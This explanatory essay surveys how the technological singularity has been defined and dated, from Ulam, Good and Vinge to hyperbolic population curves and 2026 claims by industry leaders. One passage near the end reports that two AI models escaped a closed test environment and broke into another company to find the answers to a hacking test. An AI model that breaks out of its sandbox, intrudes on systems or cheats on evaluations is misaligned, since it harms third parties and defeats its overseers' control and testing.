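# Timing the Singularity: Methods for Estimating When Technological Change Might Outrun Human Ability

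## What people mean by the technological singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technological change becomes too fast or too strange for unaided humans to produce, follow or predict. Writers differ over which of these they mean. Most connect the idea with machines more intelligent than people, although the first known use of the word in this sense was about technology in general.

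Many writers who hold that nobody can foresee what comes after the singularity still predict when it will come. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", and expected greater-than-human intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), thinks that people cannot comprehend the change with their present level of intelligence, and predicts it for around 2045. These views are compatible, since one can date an event without being able to describe its consequences. But dating an event requires saying what the event is, and the four texts behind most later definitions describe rather different events.

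### Four definitions

The term "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). In one sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation with his friend about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as before. He gives no date or mechanism, and does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. He does not mention thinking machines here, although he describes von Neumann's work on computers and automata elsewhere in the obituary. In the sentence just before, he reports von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science altogether, so the subject seems to have been human life and its values as much as technology. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near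 which a function behaves so erratically that it approaches no limit, not even infinity. It is unclear whether either man had this technical sense in mind.

The statistician Irving John Good brought machines into the discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In the same passage, which Vinge later quoted at length, Good said it was more probable than not that someone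 would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

Good's argument passes over the possibility that, even if machines can design better machines, each improvement might be harder than the last. The gains would then shrink from round to round, and there would be no explosion. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he was more modest about what it would produce. Ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His account therefore already includes a limit on prediction, as a consequence of the explosion.

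Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described the singularity as the point at which the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones makes existing models of the world fail. He compared the change to the difference between animals, which adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, and people, who can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence would open a similar gap, and it could create still greater intelligences on a shorter timescale. He listed four possible routes to such minds: artificial intelligence, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces between people and computers intimate enough to make the users superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain.

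Vinge disagreed with von Neumann, who he thought was "still thinking of normal progress". Vinge expected that progress without superhuman intelligence would bring only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. He also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. People would then own some very powerful machines and live in what they might regard as a golden age, but there would be no runaway and no further progress.

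Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, returned to defining the singularity by the speed of change. He describes it as a future period, rather than a single moment, in which technology changes so fast and with such deep effects that human life is irreversibly transformed. He also expects machines to exceed human intelligence and people to merge with them. Growth rates remain finite, he says, but become large enough that the change looks like a rupture to people who have not enhanced their brains. He thinks those who have will keep up, so the change would outrun only the abilities of present-day humans.

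The four descriptions don't all apply to an imagined century in which ordinary inventions arrive ever faster, until no institution can cope, but nobody builds a mind superior to a human one. Ulam's sentence fits that century well, and so does Kurzweil's definition, at least as worded, though he expects a different future. The century would contain no singularity in Vinge's sense and no intelligence explosion in Good's.

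In 2026, people disagreed about whether the singularity had already begun. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) reproduced a speech to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that humans find it hard to keep up, and said that it had started that year. Sam Altman, head of the rival company OpenAI, had said much the same in July. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam, 2026) collected the replies, including one from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered several definitions, including growth beyond human control, humans merging with machines and the future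 becoming impossible to foresee, and judged that the world met none of them.

Much of this disagreement is about what "singularity" means. Clark could be right about the speed of research even if no machine of Good's kind exists. The definitions also differ in how easily they can be checked. As Shivam points out, a machine either is improving its own successor without human direction or it is not. "Hard to keep up with" can't be tested until someone specifies how fast is too fast.

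### Sandberg's nine meanings

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), by Anders Sandberg, identifies nine meanings of the term in the literature. Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, complained that writers often conflate several of them. He considers the main groups to be accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence.

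Accelerating change means exponential or faster growth of technology, accompanied by economic and social change. Kurzweil is its best-known proponent. Self-improving technology is a closely related idea about what drives that growth, which is that better tools speed up the making of the next tools.

A prediction horizon is a point beyond which we can predict little or nothing from present knowledge. Sandberg attributes this meaning of "singularity" to Vinge. Either rapid change or superhuman intelligence could create such a horizon.

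The intelligence explosion is Good's loop. Sandberg lists the emergence of superintelligence separately, and reasonably so, because people might build one machine cleverer than themselves and see no runaway follow. The remaining four meanings have fewer adherents:

- A phase transition is a shift to a new form of organisation, for example one in which posthumans or artificial minds succeed humanity.
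- In a complexity disaster, growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, until a crisis changes how the system behaves.
- The inflection point is the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow.
- Infinite progress means that the rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg knew of few people, if any, who thought this plausible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of AI, observed that the three main ideas support one another in their modest versions but contradict one another in their strong ones. His example was a forecaster who extends the trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. The strong form of the prediction horizon rules this out because the forecaster would be trying to outguess a superior mind. The strong form of the intelligence explosion also rules it out, because progress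 would no longer run at the speed of human engineers and the old trend would break. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, had already separated claims about speed, superintelligence and unpredictability, and doubted that unpredictability belonged in the definition.

Definitions of the singularity differ in how far historical data can help to date it. Estimates from such data assume that the singularity grows out of some large process already under way. Accelerating change, the inflection point and the complexity disaster all fit that assumption. If technology, population or output has been speeding up for centuries, the record should show it, and one can try to extend the curve. A phase transition is harder to date because, although the record contains earlier transitions, Sandberg notes that the next one remains undefined without a detailed model of what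 is changing. He argues that historical data can probably neither support nor refute the idea of a prediction horizon or an intelligence explosion.

An intelligence explosion is hard to date from a chart of past inventions, because it begins when a machine passes a level of ability that nothing in the record has reached, and humans made every invention on the chart. A prediction horizon depends on what forecasters can know, which a chart of output doesn't measure. In one of the simplest models that Sandberg reviews, human intelligence stays level while machine intelligence rises along a straight line from far below. The machines overtake people on a definite day, with momentous results, but nothing accelerates, so a researcher who looked only for acceleration would see no warning.

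That example also suggests a way around the problem. If researchers can measure the machines directly, they can estimate when the machines will reach a chosen level and use that as a threshold event, an observable stand-in for the singularity. They cannot tell from the trend whether an explosion will follow.

### Three kinds of growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so the quantity always takes the same time to double. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The formula reaches infinity at a finite date, called the singularity date and written t*. A logistic curve is S-shaped and begins much like an exponential, then passes an inflection point and levels off towards a ceiling.

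Three hypothetical quantities all start at 100 and reach 200 after twenty years. The exponential one doubles every twenty years, the hyperbolic one reaches its singularity at year 40, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 141 | 133 | 143 |
| 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 30 | 283 | 400 | 273 |
| 35 | 336 | 800 | 315 |
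| 39 | 386 | 4,000 | 351 |
| 40 | 400 | no finite value | 360 |
| 60 | 800 | – | 559 |
| 100 | 3,200 | – | 865 |

For the first twenty years the three quantities are nearly the same. At year 10 they differ by at most 10 units, a gap that ordinary errors in historical data could hide. By year 39 the hyperbolic quantity is more than ten times as large as either of the others. Its growth rate doubles each time the quantity doubles, from 2.5 per cent a year at the start to 5 per cent and then 10 per cent. The logistic quantity's yearly gains keep increasing until it reaches its inflection point, at half its ceiling, around year 54.

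Unlike the hyperbolic and logistic curves, an exponential curve has no special date of its own. Kurzweil writes of the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and then explosive, but the position of the knee on a graph depends on how the axes are scaled. His parable of the lily pads shows that an exponential trend needs an outside limit to produce a date, in this case the size of the lake. The pads double every few days, and the lake's owner thinks it safe to go on holiday while they cover less than 1 per cent of the water. Seven doublings later, they cover the whole lake and his fish are dead.

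Anyone who dates the singularity from exponential growth needs a threshold, set independently of the trend, that the trend has to reach. The threshold need not be very exact. Making it four times as high delays the date by two doublings, and making it a thousand times as high delays it by about ten. This is why forecasters can disagree enormously about how much computing power matches a human brain and still name dates only a decade or two apart, if the doubling time is short. This tolerance for error in the threshold doesn't help them if they have chosen the wrong thing to measure.

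A hyperbolic curve is attractive largely because it reaches infinity at a finite date, t*, without assuming any outside limit. But the formula cannot be true at t*, because no population or economy becomes infinite. Sandberg does not think this disqualifies such models. The equations of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists take to mark the limits of the theory. On that reading, something the model leaves out must have taken over by t*, and the fit alone cannot identify it. Logistic curves have a different problem, because the data before the inflection point give little indication of how high the ceiling is.

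Methods that use quite different inputs therefore produce different kinds of date, even when all of these dates are called the singularity. One of the inputs is gross world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year.

| Family of methods | Starting material | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| Event-interval charts | Lists of milestones in cosmic, biological and human history | The point on which the shrinking intervals converge |
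| Hyperbolic fits | Long series for population or gross world product | The singularity date t* |
| Logistic fits | Milestones or growth series | An inflection point, possibly in the past |
| Economic growth eras | Estimates of output since prehistory | A span of years in which a faster era might begin |
| Capability trends | Computing power per dollar, AI test scores | The year in which the trend reaches a chosen human level |
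| Models of AI that speeds up AI research | Assumptions about how research effort turns into progress | A time lag, counted from some earlier AI ability |
| Expert judgement | Surveys and individual forecasts | The year by which respondents give a threshold event even odds |

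## What can be dated when the outcome cannot be predicted

In the abstract of Vinge's 1993 essay, two sentences make two claims: people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era would end shortly afterwards. The first is a date, and the second concerns an aftermath that Vinge thought nobody could foresee. The reasoning that makes them consistent has five steps:

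1. The singularity is, by definition, the arrival of minds, or of a pace of change, beyond human ability.
2. Predicting in detail what such minds would do requires abilities like theirs.
3. So what follows the singularity is largely closed to us.
4. Its date depends on causes that operate before it happens, such as the speed of computers and the effort going into research, and people can observe those causes.
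5. So its timing remains open to analysis.

The timing estimate depends on step 4, while most of the criticism is about steps 2 and 3. If the critics are right, forecasters can say more about the aftermath than Vinge supposed, but their dates are no more or less reliable.

### The 1998 discussion

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity rarely stay on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open debate followed for two weeks in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change.

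Bostrom's comment was the one that separated speed, which he called verticality, from superintelligence and unpredictability. If progress became extremely fast and superintelligence appeared, but people could still foresee a good deal, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but it does affect the argument. If unpredictability is part of the definition of a singularity, step 3 is true by definition and shows nothing about what superhuman minds would be like.

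Bostrom also objected on practical grounds that building unpredictability into the definition of the singularity created a mental block. Unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that nobody can know anything about the aftermath, however hard they try. Someone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they would have no idea which present actions would help.

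Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, forecasters could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. Most ambitiously, he suggested that a superintelligence would get its values from the people who built it and would have the power to make the world conform to them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that its likely builders might hold and ask what sort of world each would lead to. Bostrom admitted that the answer might be very hard to compute, and that nobody today could imagine what living in such a world would feel like.

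The prediction from values is the most informative of these but also the least secure, because it assumes that the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that they might make a mistake. In 2026, according to the newsletter Telling the Future, Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, said that developers were "not clearly on track" to work out how to align AI with human interests.

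The physicist Michael Nielsen argued from physical law that if nothing can send a signal faster than light, a superhuman mind cannot either, and people can know this without knowing anything else about that mind. He also pointed out that predictions don't have to be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure who would win, but it was reasonable to give Clinton a much better chance than Dole.

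Step 2 usually gets its appeal from the comparison that superhuman minds would be to us as we are to goldfish or insects. In a selection of posts from the debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney argued that insects predict people rather well at the level of detail that matters to them. A butterfly flees from large animals, including humans, and some humans do want to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without understanding what people think. Humans might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds while understanding very little of their mental life.

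Finney's example shows that a lesser mind can have a useful model of a greater one. But insects evolved their instincts over a vast number of generations, as those with the wrong instincts died, whereas people would be meeting superhuman minds for the first time.

Hanson replied instead that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas a creature with human powers of abstraction could understand higher minds in general terms, if slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He had even come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, while drawing on enormous amounts of processing outside its awareness. Such a creature would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

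Vinge noticed that most sceptics in his earlier conversations had doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human, whereas Hanson's commenters mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. He now claimed that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He thought this mild form of his claim very credible, although his intuition still favoured the strong one.

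The mild form is much easier to defend, and it is compatible with everything Bostrom and Nielsen proposed. Under it, step 3 is roughly like a weak chess player's game against Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten the world champion the year before. The player can predict with some confidence who will win, but not which moves the machine will choose.

### Arrival and transformation

In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) accepted the milder wording and said the central issue was now timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants kept improving their technology for another billion years, the result might be very hard for us to envision. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected superhuman AI within a few decades and thought it would transform itself and the world within a few years after that. Hanson wanted to see the analysis behind those numbers.

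Vinge had offered his analogy with animals and people, extended to machines that would run simulations faster than a human brain can. Hanson took this to mean that the rate of progress rises with processor speed. He said that if growth in world product is a fair measure of progress, the historical record contradicts this theory in two ways. Progress sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and over the last century computers became vastly faster without much increase in the rate of progress.

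Finney replied that there might be a threshold that computers were still too weak to have reached. He expected machines to supply most of the world's thinking power within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as ours, the world's ability to solve problems might grow a thousandfold or more. Hanson answered that even if total computing power was what mattered, and it kept growing at its current rate once it dominated the economy, the doubling time would be perhaps two years. He wasn't sure this was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind.

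The exchange ended without agreement. In a later post headed *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) repeated that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that progress would then be harder to understand. He said this left the form of the world afterwards entirely open. He called it foolish to bet but still ranked the possibilities, putting a very sudden takeoff first and no singularity second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. Hanson (1998) gave up, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do, and that Vinge was unwilling to defend his opinions about how soon and how fast.

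This was slightly unfair to Vinge, who had given an argument, though a thin one. But Hanson had identified a problem with step 4. Vinge's claim involves two dates, one for the arrival of superhuman intelligence and one for the transformation of the world. People can measure the causes of the arrival because they come before it. How long the transformation takes depends on what superhuman minds do and how hard they find each further improvement, and steps 2 and 3 give reasons to think we can't work this out in detail. The five-step argument therefore supports estimating the first date but casts doubt on estimates of the second.

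### Dating a collision

Two trains are 60 kilometres apart on a single track, approaching each other at 80 and 100 kilometres an hour. They will collide in twenty minutes. An engineer can calculate this without knowing where the carriages will come to rest, which depends on couplings, embankments and many other things that don't affect the time of impact.

However, forecasters of superhuman AI have no measure as good as the engineer's distance between the trains. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He used estimates of the brain's processing power to judge when computer hardware would match it, and considered ways of creating the software. The hardware part resembles the train problem because it has a distance, the gap in processing power, and a speed, the rate at which hardware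 improves, but the software part is harder to measure.

Vinge's hypothetical "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law" shows how badly hardware trends could mislead a forecaster. It holds that the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power, so each doubling of hardware power adds the same fixed amount to what software can do. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.) Thirty years of doubling every two years would make hardware about 33,000 times as powerful, while software would advance by fifteen equal steps. A forecaster who watched only the hardware would think the singularity was approaching quickly when there was little progress toward it. Vinge didn't claim that the rule was true, but he thought something like it was the most likely reason the singularity might never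 come.

The trains also keep a steady speed, but AI progress may not, because AI systems now help to build their successors. Telling the Future cites Anthropic's report that its models wrote 80 per cent of its new code in May 2026. People can still observe this help before the event, as a cause of it, so step 4 still applies, but the speed of past progress becomes a less reliable guide to the speed of future progress.

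Vinge's list of scenarios included a singularity that people would not recognise. If that is possible, a forecaster has to say beforehand what would count as a singularity.

### Choosing a threshold event

Forecasters can choose among several threshold events, and the table compares three. Its last column is based on a hypothetical scenario in which a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI system better at AI research than the best people, appears in year 0. The pace of research then doubles every year. World output initially grows at 3 per cent a year, and that rate doubles only every five years, because factories take time to build and customers take time to change their habits.

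| Threshold event | What observers would measure | What they could dispute | Year reached in the invented history |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A superhuman AI researcher | The quality of AI research done by machines and by the best people | Which research tasks count, and who judges them | 0 |
| A decade of progress in one year | The pace of research compared with an earlier period | Which decade is the standard, and progress in what | 3 |
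| World output growing 30 per cent a year | Gross world product | How many years the growth has to last | 17 |

Three forecasters could agree on every fact in this history and still give dates seventeen years apart. The gap between the second and third rows depends on what "progress" means. If it means output, a decade of progress in one year is almost the same threshold as growth of 30 per cent, because an economy that grows 3 per cent a year takes nine years to grow by 30 per cent. If it means research, the two thresholds can be far apart. Finney expected such a gap, with new ideas leaving the laboratories much faster than society could adopt them. Hanson replied that there have always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which society absorbs change has long limited growth. His point is a reason to expect the economic threshold to come late.

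The thresholds need not arrive in this order. Large numbers of machines only as good as ordinary workers might raise output growth to 30 per cent before any machine surpassed the best researchers.

Crossing a threshold also does not establish that a singularity in Vinge's sense has happened. Growth of 30 per cent a year doubles output in about 2.6 years. Hanson thought that even a two-year doubling, which requires growth of about 41 per cent a year, might be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

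Without an agreed threshold, the singularity can be given almost any date. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, argued that it had already happened, because language, writing, money and law had linked people into firms that could make things no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747. He also imagined human beings dissolving into a soup of thinking abilities. A science-fiction writer would call that a singularity because no story could continue past it, while an economist might record the same events as a modest rise in national product.

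Michael Lorrey reached the opposite conclusion in the same debate. He defined the singularity as the limit of what an observer can imagine. People's imagination would grow along with their intelligence, so the limit would keep moving ahead of them and they would never reach it. Step 4 fails on that definition because no set of causes fixes a date. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity. He still used the word "singularity" because he expected the change to be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, which is more than people have adapted to before.

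Vinge also suggested some signs that the singularity was approaching. Engineers would stop designing the largest computer systems in every detail and turn to less predictable methods resembling those of biology. The most effective research organisations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers. Technology would cause lasting unemployment instead of moving jobs from one sector to another. The neural networks behind present AI systems, which engineers train on data instead of programming rule by rule, fit the first sign fairly well. Such signs are evidence of the direction of change, but they are little help in estimating when the singularity would arrive.

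### Whether it has already begun

On a podcast released on 25 July 2026, Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." His remark is a good test of these distinctions. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* reports that Elon Musk had said much the same in January, and that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin thought humanity seemed to be approaching the singularity. Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* adds that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had placed humanity at the foothills of the singularity in May, and that Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dismissed such talk as invention.

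Altman did not name a threshold. The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he said AI had been advancing along an exponential curve with no single tipping point. His June 2025 essay, quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, describes a singularity that "happens bit by bit", on one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If the curve looks the same from every point on it, someone could have made the same remark in 1990 or could make it in 2040, and no observation would count against it.

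Another claim in the 2025 essay, that humanity is "past the event horizon", is easier to test. A black hole's event horizon is the boundary past which nothing can return, though a traveller might not notice crossing it. If Altman meant that nobody can now turn back, an effective worldwide halt to AI development would prove him wrong. He may not have meant this, since he also said in July that the curve could still "go one way or another".

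The remark becomes true or false once the singularity is given a definite threshold. If the threshold is world output growing by 30 per cent a year, the remark was plainly false. If it is AI surpassing human intelligence in every area, Altman had forecast the year before that this could take until 2030. If it is a decade of progress in one year, the remark is harder to rule out, at least in some fields. Later in 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Someone who counted only progress in mathematics might therefore accept the remark, but not someone who counted housing or transport.

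The remark is hardest to defend under definitions based on self-improvement. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) argue that a singularity requires a system that repeatedly improves itself and exceeds human intelligence, and they find neither. The numbers that determine how a language model behaves stay fixed while it runs, so it learns nothing from what it does. Models help write code and produce training data, but people start and direct the process. Riemer and Peter also deny that human and machine intelligence lie on a single scale on which one could overtake the other.

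Their first requirement is stricter than Good's. A machine that designed a better successor would start the intelligence explosion he described, even if it never altered itself. Their ladder argument is a fair objection to vague claims about machines surpassing humans, but it doesn't apply to a threshold limited to one kind of work, such as AI research.

The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg describes a test closer to Good's idea. AI would do most of the research cycle while the human share kept shrinking, gains in one field would carry over to others, and each generation would help build a much stronger successor in less time than the last. In its analysis of Altman's remark, the site found no benchmark showing this and noted that he sells the systems he is judging. This is a reason to ask him for more evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

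Much of the press coverage linked the remark to an incident OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier. Two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test of hacking ability. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who replied that the singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. The break-in is serious evidence about how well companies control their systems, but weak evidence about the singularity under any of the three thresholds, since it shows neither faster growth nor faster research, and hacking a company is not AI research.

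### Forecasts that change the date

In the train example, the calculated time of impact assumes that neither driver hears about it. Governments and companies do hear forecasts about AI, and their responses can move the date in either direction.

Vinge described how a forecast might bring the date forward. In his scenario, two states each run a military programme to build a superhuman intellect, both convinced that whoever finishes first will win permanently. Each spies on the other with improving technology, the race shortens, and in its final hours both take very large risks. A milder version occurs in ordinary business. In the 1998 discussion, Sandberg observed that the industry's own expectations help to drive Moore's law, and investors who believe a breakthrough is close may pay for the computers that bring it closer.

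Later in 2026, however, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow down how fast they improve their models, citing the speed of recent progress and the attack on Hugging Face. He also asked for international agreements and for outside safety organisations to have access to the companies' internal models. Altman supported the proposal, about two months after saying that the singularity had arrived, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". These statements do not themselves delay anything, but the people who made them have the power to slow development.

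Suppose a forecaster correctly calculates that, at the present pace, a superhuman AI researcher is six years away. After two years the leading companies become alarmed, possibly because people believed the forecast, and halve their pace. The remaining four years of work now take eight, so the system arrives in year ten. The forecaster estimated the work correctly but missed the date by four years.

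## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

Most of the hyperbolic curves that forecasters use come from one equation:

X′ = gX^φ

X is the quantity that grows, such as a population or a stock of knowledge. X′ is the amount it gains per year, and g is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent φ (phi) determines how strongly X's current size affects its growth. Dividing both sides of X′ = gX^φ by X gives the growth rate, gX^(φ−1). Sandberg distinguishes three cases.

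If φ = 1, the growth rate is g whatever the size of X. X then grows exponentially as X = X₀e^(gt), where X₀ is the starting value, and there is no singularity date.

If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as X gets larger. With φ = 0, X gains the same amount every year, and with φ = ½ it eventually grows like the square of time. X never becomes infinite in either case.

If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises with X. Dividing both sides of the equation by X^φ and integrating over time gives

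1/X^(φ−1) = 1/X₀^(φ−1) − (φ − 1)gt

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it must reach zero, and X is infinite at that moment. If r is the initial growth rate, this takes 1/((φ − 1)r) years. A quantity now growing at 2 per cent a year would become infinite in 50 years if φ = 2, 100 years if φ = 1.5 and 500 years if φ = 1.1. A forecaster therefore has to know φ quite precisely.

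Sandberg reports that some economists accept only φ = 1. They reject higher exponents because these imply infinite knowledge in finite time, which they consider impossible, and lower exponents because these imply that knowledge began at a definite date. Sandberg thinks this asks too much of a simple model, which can describe growth well for a limited period even if it does not hold for all time.

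Writers on world population mostly use φ = 2, which means that a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, solves this case by working with 1/X instead of X. The rate of change of 1/X is −X′/X², which equals −g. So 1/X loses the same amount every year, and its graph is a straight line sloping down to zero. If t* is the date when the line reaches zero and C stands for 1/g, then

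X = C/(t* − t)

The growth rate on this curve is 1/(t* − t), which is 2 per cent fifty years before t* and 10 per cent ten years before. Each doubling takes half the time that remains, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

The straight line can also be used to estimate t* from data. The world had two billion people in 1930 and three billion in 1960. With X in billions, 1/X fell from 0.500 to 0.333, a drop of 0.167 in thirty years. At that rate, 1/X would reach zero after another sixty years, so t* is 2020. With more than two data points, the usual method is least squares, which chooses the constants that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the data.

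### The 1960 population forecast

The best-known date from this method is Friday 13 November 2026, from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). The paper begins with the standard logistic model, in which a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded. That model worked reasonably well for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. But people can communicate and form coalitions, so the authors suggested treating humanity as a single player in a game against nature. More people might then make the coalition more effective, so the growth rate would rise with population.

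To test this, they searched the literature for estimates of world population since the time of Christ, discarded those that seemed to copy one another, and kept 24. They fitted the curve

N = K/(t* − t)^k

where N is the number of people and k is a second exponent, linked to the first by φ = 1 + 1/k. Least squares gave K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and t* = 2026.87, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. The exponent k corresponds to a φ of about 2.01. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7 per cent.

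The .87 falls within a day or so of 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko calls the choice of day a joke. The margin of 5.5 years makes the day meaningless anyway. That margin also assumes that the formula is right, and other constants can fit nearly as well. rf.mokslasplius.lt's *End of the world in 2026?* has an interactive version of the curve and notes that a date around 2100 fits reasonably well if k is 1.17.

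Von Foerster and his colleagues defended their extrapolation by saying that it went only 4 per cent beyond the period their data covered. They also calculated that, with the evidence of their own day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. However, the 4 per cent is measured in years. In doublings, almost all of the curve lay outside the data, because the population on it doubles about five times between the time of Christ and 1958 and infinitely often between 1958 and t*.

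Yakovenko's results also cast doubt on the claim about Elizabeth I. He fitted the population record from 10,000 BCE to 1700 with a curve that starts out exponential, becomes hyperbolic and reaches infinity in 3130. Only the data from 1700 to 2000 give a date near 2026, which he puts at 2030. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) likewise found two straight lines in the graph of 1/N, where a single hyperbola would give one line.

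The 1960 curve also fails in the distant past, as the paper pointed out. Traced backwards, it reaches a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

They wrote mainly to argue for population control. They believed technology would continue to feed the growing population, as it always had, so their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population constant, which would mean roughly halving the birth rate. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

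According to Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End*, the demographer Ansley Coale wrote to *Science* in 1961 that most of his colleagues had taken the paper as a joke and that its theory could not withstand scrutiny. Von Foerster and his co-authors replied that human growth depends on more than fertility and mortality, and suggested that Coale find a physicist to help him with the equations. Some physicists were more sympathetic, including Keay (1961), who credited the theory's success to a previously unrecognised factor in population growth in a New Zealand newspaper article.

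Other critics objected that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply. These limits rule out the last few years of the curve. About a quarter of the population are women of childbearing age, so if each had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25 per cent a year. The curve passes that rate about four years before t*. But the limits don't imply that the curve would fail in the 1970s or the 1990s, and for some decades it did better than the demographers' own forecasts.

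### How the forecast failed

The date passed last month, when a little over eight billion people were alive. Later writers often round k to 1 and use N = 215,000/(2027 − t), with N in millions. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) gives almost the same constants. The table compares both versions with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | 1960 formula | Rounded formula | Actual population |
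|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1958 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| 2025 | 96 | 107.5 | 8.2 |

The choice of constants affects when the forecast seems to have failed. The population was already slightly behind the rounded formula in 1958 but stayed ahead of the original one for decades. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a 1975 letter to *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and his own 1987 letter, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead in 1994, roughly halfway to the date. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it began to fall behind around 1993, which is close enough to Willms's date to mark the same crossing.

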